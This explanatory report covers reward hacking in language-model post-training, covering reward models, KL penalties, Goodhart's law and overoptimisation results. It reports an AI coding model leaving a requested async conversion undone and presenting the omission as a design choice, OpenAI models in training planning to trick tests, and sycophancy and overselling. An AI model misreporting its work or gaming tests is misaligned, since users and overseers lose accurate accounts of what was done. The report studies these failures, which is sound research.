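# Reward hacking in language-model post-training: when looking finished is rewarded over being finished

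## What does it mean to reward a model for looking finished?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, but reward hacking is harder to spot in them because whoever scores a text or a piece of code can usually see how it looks more easily than what it achieved.

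In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher recounts asking Claude Opus 4.5, a since-superseded Anthropic model, to convert a Python codebase to "async" code, in which one task can pause while another proceeds, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered the conversion and called for tests. It then added async versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones, built none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed only because the code they covered had not changed. In its closing summary, the model described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". The researcher found through a quick spot check that things did not work. When he asked the model directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it answered that it had not.

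The new functions existed and the tests did pass, so anyone judging the job by the test results and the summary would have recorded a success. One possible explanation is that training had rewarded work that looks like this. To assess that explanation, we need to know something about where the rewards come from.

### How post-training works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model continues text but doesn't respond to it as an assistant would. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares the two kinds of model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida and a series of calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answered in two sentences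 and stopped. Post-training is all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the training recipe that most later ones build on. Researchers at OpenAI used it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, with help from about 40 contractors they called labellers. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts, and its own answers were not scored.

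Scores enter with comparisons. On a further set of prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs). They then trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair a labeller would prefer. The link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

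$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers to it, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives. The fraction on the right, called the logistic function, turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $r$ to fit these probabilities to the labellers' choices. Only differences in score matter, and each difference equals the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer one answer to the other. Suppose two answers are equally correct but one sounds more assured, and labellers pick the assured one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the assured answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula doesn't include the labellers' reasons for choosing an answer. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists what the single score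 has to combine: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the labeller's psychology and the interface used for the comparison.

Reinforcement learning then optimises that number. The model in training, which the field calls the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves pretraining skills, the quantity to maximise is

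$$E\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $y$ is an answer the policy writes to the prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model from which it started. On average the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the score still rises while the result the developers want gets worse.

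The penalty restrains the policy but does not correct the score. At the exact optimum of this formula, the odds of one answer against another equal their starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the assured answer's advantage of 0.41 multiplies its odds by about 58. If both answers were equally likely at the start, a 60 to 40 preference among labellers would then produce a policy that gives the assured answer almost every time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the figure shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

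Developers have since added other sources of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *The RLHF Book* traces the name to the autumn of 2024. It estimates that DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, used only about 5% of its compute on post-training, and that share has since grown considerably across the field. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper, says the programmatic check removes a component that could be gamed, the learned reward model. That is true, but a test suite can also miss what matters, as the async case shows. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code, alongside user ratings as a stand-in for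 helpful conversation.

Essays, research plans and advice have no answer key, so developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. They have another language model judge each response against the criteria, then combine the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Large developers appear to mix methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports that use rubrics, model-written judgments and programmatic checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answers among the factors the company considers. In this report, "grader" means whatever assigns the score, whether a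 person, a reward model, a test suite or an automated judge.

### What counts as reward hacking

Training optimises a score called the proxy reward. This score is an imperfect measure of the true objective, which is the result the developers want. Reward hacking here means scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy as hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test for actual hacking, requiring the trained policy to do worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. Under that test, a model that becomes far more useful overall but also learns to flatter users has not hacked its reward. Complaints about deployed assistants often concern habits like this in models that are otherwise better than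 their predecessors, which is a good reason to prefer the looser definition.

Four kinds of behaviour recur in those complaints:

- Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user where correction or qualification is called for.
- Laziness is doing less of a task than the user asked when the model could have done more.
- Overselling is reporting work as more complete, correct or verified than the model's own evidence supports.
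- Task gaming covers actions that seem to complete a task but do not, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

The async case combines laziness, in the conversion left undone, with overselling, in the summary that presented the omission as a design choice.

None of these labels fits an honest error, such as misreading an instruction or losing track of progress. These mistakes should fall in both directions, so a model making them would sometimes describe finished work as unfinished. Errors that consistently make the work look better to the grader need another explanation. The model may still be sincerely misjudging its work, since training could reward it for overestimating what it has done. The definition of reward hacking does not require the model to know that its claims are wrong.

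Lack of ability is harder to rule out. A model is lazy only if it could have done more, so the relevant evidence is whether it does more when someone asks again, allows more time or divides the task into smaller parts. The async case gives mixed evidence. When the researcher explicitly told the model to remove the old functions, it still did not remove all of them, and it again left this out of its summary. He describes the episode as a mixture of alignment and capability problems. Inability would excuse the missing work but not the summary, because a model that cannot finish a conversion can still report that it is unfinished.

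To deceive deliberately, a model would have to represent the truth and choose its words in order to mislead. Reward hacking doesn't require this, because training can reinforce a misleading habit without any such intention. Rogero describes an image classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more cases, and nobody would say it planned to do so. He also reproduces reasoning traces in which OpenAI models in training spelled out how they would trick a test, so intention, or something that functions like it, is sometimes present. The final output alone rarely shows whether it is. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's statements were true, not whether the model was honest. Measuring honesty would have required comparing the statements with the model's beliefs, which they had no way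 to infer.

### Three proxies

Training often uses user approval as a proxy for whether the model helped. This approval comes from labellers' preferences and sometimes from buttons in the product. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it later acknowledged that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Praise is an easy way to win approval. A model can call a weak business plan promising without analysing it and will rarely get a thumbs-down, while carefully explaining the plan's flaws takes work and may well get one.

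When graders cannot easily check an answer, they take a confident style as a sign that it is correct. Lambert's *Over Optimization* includes a standard example of a policy exploiting its reward model, in which verbose, confident-sounding responses score well without being more helpful. A model can get part of this effect by leaving out the word "probably", which makes an answer seem better researched than it is.

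A longer task looks finished when the run terminates cleanly, with no error messages, all tests passing and a tidy list of completed items. The easiest way to reach such an ending is often to avoid the part of the task most likely to fail visibly, as the coding model did when it left the old functions in use.

### Four steps, and what would count against each

The claim that training on these proxies caused the behaviour users complain about has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

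The explanation requires a grader that prefers a response that looks better to one that is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but disagreement does not push a policy towards a particular manner of answering unless it consistently favours that manner. Pairs in which one response looks better and the other is better can test for this preference. If graders choose the better response as reliably in these pairs as in others, or if a test suite fails a codebase that nobody has converted, the explanation does not hold for that grader.

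Training must also amplify the preference. Pretraining text already contains a lot of flattery and bluff, so the behaviour has to become more common on the same prompts during reinforcement learning. A flat or falling rate as the score rises would be evidence against this step. But human feedback can reduce such behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That comparison includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

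A model that exploits tests during training might still finish its work in ordinary use, where tasks differ from the training tasks and no grader scores the result. If records of real use showed that models with extensive reward training oversell their work or stop early no more often than comparable models without it, that would be evidence that the behaviour does not carry over. Results from artificial test settings are relevant here only to the extent that those settings resemble what people actually ask for.

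Finally, no other cause should explain the complaint better. A model may stop early because it cannot do the rest, because it has nearly filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), or because the company running the service told it to be brief. It may flatter because people flatter one another in the text it learned from. Changing one factor at a time can separate these causes. If the async model had completed the conversion with a larger context window and the same training, the reward would be a poor explanation for the missing work. The reward explanation would be stronger if retraining the same model with a grader that penalised undisclosed omissions ended the behaviour, and weaker if the omissions continued at the same rate.

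## Why does optimising an imperfect measure stop helping?

A grader's slight preference for appearance matters because training can enlarge it. The theory of imperfect measures describes when this happens and when the damage outgrows the benefit. It began in monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control an outcome, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In post-training, the measure is the proxy reward, and training optimises it by making high-scoring answers more likely.

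### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four variants, each with a different reason why a high score may not mean a good result. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) considered how each would apply to a language model trained on a reward model.

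Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's quality plus an error that depends on incidental wording. The highest-scoring of several answers will tend to be good, but its error will also tend to be positive, so on average its score overstates its quality.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure works over the usual range of answers and fails outside it. If the longer answer was always better in the labellers' comparisons, a reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. The policy can then write answers far longer than any the labellers saw. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

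Length can also mislead when answers aren't extremely long. Informative answers are often long, so length correlates with quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, where the measured feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires something that is trying to game the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. Rogero's overview includes later reasoning traces in which OpenAI models in training planned how to trick a test, and these seem to be an example of adversarial Goodhart.

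### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest kind of optimisation to work through. A model writes n answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the sum of quality (how well the answer serves the user) and polish (how good it looks for other reasons). Suppose also that quality and polish vary independently from answer to answer, each following a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

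The sum then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages about 2.50. Quality and polish contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for about 1.25 of the winning score on average. Grading on quality alone would have picked an answer with an average quality of about 1.77. Rewarding polish as well loses nearly 30% of that possible improvement, but the chosen answer is still much better than a typical one.

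A longer search doesn't change the proportion. With 1,000 answers, the winner's quality averages about 2.3. Gao and colleagues derive the general rule that quality's share of the winning score equals its variance divided by the total variance. If polish had a standard deviation of 2, quality's share would drop to a fifth, and the highest-scoring of 16 answers would have an average quality of only 0.79. With noise of this kind, the score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation still produces better answers.

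The result changes if polish has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an answer's polish exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. Among a million answers, the greatest polish is typically about 100, while the greatest quality is still about 5. The highest-scoring answer is almost always the one with the most polish, and its quality is on average close to that of a randomly chosen answer. Choosing from far fewer answers would have improved quality somewhat, but choosing from a million loses nearly all of that improvement.

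Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of answers that score above a threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that for power-law errors, the type in the example, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. For normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) classifies cases as benign, weak or strong Goodhart, according to how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's.

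Selecting for polish can make answers worse than average only if polish reduces quality. If the two are independent, it can only waste the search. Suppose each unit of polish removes one unit of quality but earns three points from the grader, for a net gain of two points. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has a score of about 3.95 and a polish of about 1.58, but its quality is 0.79 below average, which is worse than choosing an answer at random.

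Losing some quality to polish does not produce this reversal on its own. If a unit of polish removes half a unit of quality and earns one point, the winner's quality is still about 1.18 above average, only slightly lower than in the original example. This kind of harm requires both a grader that overvalues polish and a model that gives up quality to supply it, perhaps by saving effort.

### What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

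Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities from which answers come instead of choosing among finished answers. With the KL penalty in place, we can calculate where that process would end if it ran to completion. As before, the policy $\pi$ should maximise its average reward minus $\beta$, the price of moving, times its KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $r(y)$ for the reward for answer $y$. Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1:

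$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)] + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting model with each answer reweighted by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$.

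The formula also gives the effect on any feature of the answers, such as their length or whether they contain praise. Write $g(y)$ for the feature and $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the average of $g$ under the reweighted policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} E_\lambda[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g, r)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the policy is still the starting model, so a feature's average initially grows at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers. This covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, even if the feature does not cause the higher scores. The amount of padding can therefore increase even when the grader responds only to the information that usually accompanies padding.

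*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves versions of this result and uses them to study agreement with users' false beliefs. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between answers with it and answers without it, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature found in half the answers and about 0.01 for one found in 1%. For a given reward gap, optimisation therefore acts fastest on features that about half the answers have at the start, and it cannot make an answer more likely if the starting model never gives it. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the reward.

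The covariance with the reward describes only the first part of training. As $\beta$ falls, the exponential gives more and more weight to the very highest scores, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few extreme answers can reverse the direction in which a behaviour moves. A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the reversal visible. A model has three possible answers. It gives a good one and a middling one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At the start, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, because the bad answer is so rare. Applying the reweighting formula gives these averages:

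| Price of moving, β | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 0.861 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

The proxy reward rises throughout. Acceptability rises while the policy replaces middling answers with good ones, then falls once few middling answers remain and the policy starts replacing good answers with bad ones. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would not notice this decline. The bad answer becomes more common from the beginning, even while answers are improving on average.

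Here a high enough $\beta$ prevents the damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that no value of $\beta$ does so when the reward has a heavy tail. A policy can move a small probability, proportional to $1/t$, onto answers that score above a very high threshold $t$. This raises the average reward by a fixed amount, because the high scores offset the rarity of the answers. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A policy can therefore earn a very large average reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model and no more useful.

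They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored random strings of text. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored random strings and 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores for the chat model's texts looked close to normal, and those for the random strings showed no firm evidence of a heavy tail. An automated search for high-scoring text also didn't find a way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using its best result 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so heavier tails could exist beyond it.

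Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, quality can increase without limit as the penalty falls. They doubt that this independence holds in practice. In their example, a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the model overrates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a formal account that does not assume independence.

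### Measuring overoptimisation

Testing whether real reward models behave like this requires knowing the true objective, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and treated its scores as the true objective. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against those proxies, which let them track the proxy and gold scores together.

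In both methods of optimisation they tested, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. They fitted each method with a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

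with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ how quickly it wears off. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n sampling and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose these forms because they fitted, and did not derive them from a theory. The best-of-n curve did pass a demanding check, however: having settled on it with data up to 1,000 samples, they used it to predict results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

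Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to extremal Goodhart, so they take its decline as a sign that larger reward models remain accurate further from their training data. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

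The KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Stopping training earlier would have had about the same effect. The researchers caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Correlated Proxies* also treats a larger reward model as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Over five runs, training with no penalty lowered the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best-tuned KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. A chi-squared penalty, which rises much more steeply for answers the starting model would rarely give, reached 16.94, but its advantage over the KL penalty is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Both experiments suggest that a penalty works by keeping the policy near the region where the proxy is informative, and neither gives evidence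 that it makes a faulty score more accurate.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

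Another response is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that dividing the optimisation into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, so each additional round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

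These curves are limited as evidence about users' complaints because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth. An answer that the gold model wrongly scores highly therefore counts as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, including cases where labellers choose something that only appears to match their intent. The curves measure the harm from a reward model's failure to copy its labeller. Copying a labeller who prefers appearance would cause further harm, which larger reward models or more comparisons from the same labellers would not obviously reduce.

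### Could any proxy be safe to optimise?

It is hard to find a simplified reward that leaves out details but never leads training astray. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the other two more. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot simply cleans or doesn't clean each room, the proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

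The reversal returns if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 point from the proxy, and one that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen gets 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary their probabilities freely, the only proxies that never reverse a ranking are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities. If two rewards order policies differently, some small shift in probabilities will raise one average and lower the other.

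The theorem is relevant to language models because they choose their words by probability. It still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only policies that act almost without randomness. For a finite list of policies, however, any true reward has at least one useful proxy that orders the list somewhat differently but never reverses a ranking. This gives some support to using a reward to produce a few candidate models and then testing each before release.

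The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a proxy counts as hackable if even one reversal exists, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are usually harmless omissions. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and in 2022 they judged that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

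To predict when training on a proxy would start to lower the true reward, a theory has to follow the path that training takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) does this with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both.

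Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where the probability of some action is zero and can't fall further. Training can then raise the proxy only by moving along the face, which may lower the true reward. Nearly the same thing happens in the table of three answers. Once the policy has almost stopped giving the middling answer, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing good answers with bad ones. The true reward may start to fall at each further face the policy reaches, and this risk is greater if the proxy and true directions were far apart to begin with.

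This picture leads to a stopping rule, for which the developer first chooses an angle $\theta$ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and stops training when this ratio falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Beyond that point, some reward function within $\theta$ of the proxy would begin to fall, and the developer cannot know whether that is the true reward.

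Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every one of these declines, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule gives no protection if the developer sets $\theta$ too low. For a language model, estimating $\theta$ well would require the costly evaluation of the true objective that the proxy was meant to replace.

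### From possible harm to actual harm

The evidence does not support the 2026 survey's strong claim that overoptimisation is structurally guaranteed whenever training optimises a compressed version of what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong number for every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. The paper cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among finished answers, which found that true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The 19.3% figure from the simulated environments also suggests that the problem is common but not universal, although the researchers chose the mix of environments, so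 the figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in language models.

Training can also fail without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a reward that correctly ranks the best answer first but gives a bad answer a middling score. Because that score is above the policy's initial average, the policy can move towards the bad answer and stay near it for a long time. Fixing only the errors that rank a bad answer first would not solve this problem. The problem also makes a lazy or flattering model harder to diagnose, because training may have stalled at that habit, and more training on the same reward might remove it.

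True reward can also stay flat while the proxy rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained models for legal reasoning on a proxy made of surface features. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which depended on correctness, stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the two averaged 1.02 and 0.03. The researchers designed the proxy this way deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can improve appearance without improving correctness when the reward measures appearance. It does not show how much of a commercial developer's reward does the same.

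*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause outcomes far worse than doing without the agent, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, a suitable proxy improves on present performance, even if it carries little information. Both results allow for a long period in which better optimisation helps, and neither shows how close any existing model is to the level of capability that causes harm.

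A developer would need more practical quantities, such as how much a given set of comparisons can improve the model before further optimisation stops being worthwhile. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this question and looks for limits that apply to any method of turning comparisons into a reward. The covariance formula gives a more direct test for a particular behaviour. The developer can collect answers from the model before reinforcement learning, score them with the grader, and check whether those that flatter, overstate or stop early score higher than the rest.

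## When is it cheaper to look finished than to finish?

Whether answers that stop early score higher than the rest depends on what the grader can see and how much effort the work takes. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment contracts, where an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They showed that tying pay strongly to the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may put less effort into encouraging curiosity, which the school can't measure.

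Suppose the employee puts effort $t_1$ into the measured task and $t_2$ into the other, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and earns $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$. The employee adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it pays. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so effort on it stops where $\partial C/\partial t_2 = 0$. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, which means this point can lie well above zero. Differentiating the condition gives

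$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $C_{12}$ is the rate at which effort on one task makes the other more costly, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the employee does more of it. If both tasks draw on the same limited hours, $C_{12}$ is positive, and raising $\alpha$ moves effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. When the lost work is valuable enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

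Much of this carries over to a language model in training. The proxy reward takes the place of pay, and $1/\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for it. A length limit forces a trade-off between tasks, because a model that uses its words on a polished summary has fewer left for the work. A fixed wage corresponds to giving every answer the same reward, which leaves the policy where it started.

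Unlike an employee, a model doesn't get tired, so extra work doesn't count against a policy unless the reward penalises it, for example through a length penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and that optimisation then favours whichever takes less computation. But two answers with the same score are reinforced equally, however much computation each took. The answer that takes less computation has an advantage if the score includes a length penalty, or if that answer earns the score more reliably. Fabrication can be more reliable because a model can fabricate a proof of any theorem, including those it can't prove.

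The employee in the economists' model also understands the contract and could work out how to exploit it on the first day. A policy has to produce an exploit during training and be rewarded for it before the exploit becomes more common. Employees also dislike risk, which gives employers a further reason to keep performance pay low. Standard training maximises average reward, so a false claim that works half the time earns half the full reward on average.

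### When does a false claim pay?

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. A model that tries a task has probability $p = 0.4$ of completing it. Trying makes the response longer, which incurs a length penalty of $c = 0.15$. Completed work earns a reward of 1, and an honest report that the task isn't done earns $h = 0.2$. A false claim of success earns 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability $d$, and 1 otherwise.

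Three policies matter at these values, with the following average rewards:

- Skip the work and claim success: $1 - d$
- Work, and claim success even after failing: $p + (1-p)(1-d) - c$
- Work, and report failures honestly: $p + (1-p)h - c$

Subtracting the first reward from the second leaves $pd - c$, so working earns more than skipping the work once $d$ exceeds $c/p$, which is 0.375. The gain is $pd$ because working helps only when it succeeds and the grader would otherwise have caught the lie. Subtracting the second reward from the third leaves $(1-p)(h + d - 1)$, so honesty earns more than lying once $d$ exceeds $1 - h$, which is 0.8. A model could also skip the work and admit it, but that earns 0.2, less than the 0.37 it earns by working and reporting honestly.

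| Chance of catching a false claim, d | Skip the work, claim success | Work, lie about failures | Work, report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.31 | **0.37** |

When a grader catches one in five false claims of completion, the highest-scoring policy does no work and averages 0.80. When the grader catches nine in ten, the highest-scoring policy completes 40% of its tasks, reports the rest as unfinished and averages 0.37. A developer who compared only average scores would think the first policy was much better.

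Laziness and overselling have different causes here. The length penalty appears only in the first threshold, so removing it would stop the model from skipping work but leave it just as likely to lie about failures. The credit for honest reports appears only in the second threshold. If the grader catches half of all false claims, the model works as hard as an honest one, but it fails 60% of its tasks and misreports every failure.

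On a harder task, with a 0.25 chance of success, the first threshold rises to 0.6. If the chance of success is below about 0.19, trying is never the best option, so the model reports success if the grader is lax and reports that it has done nothing if the grader is strict. On this account, a model that can tell hard tasks from easy ones should skip the hard ones most often.

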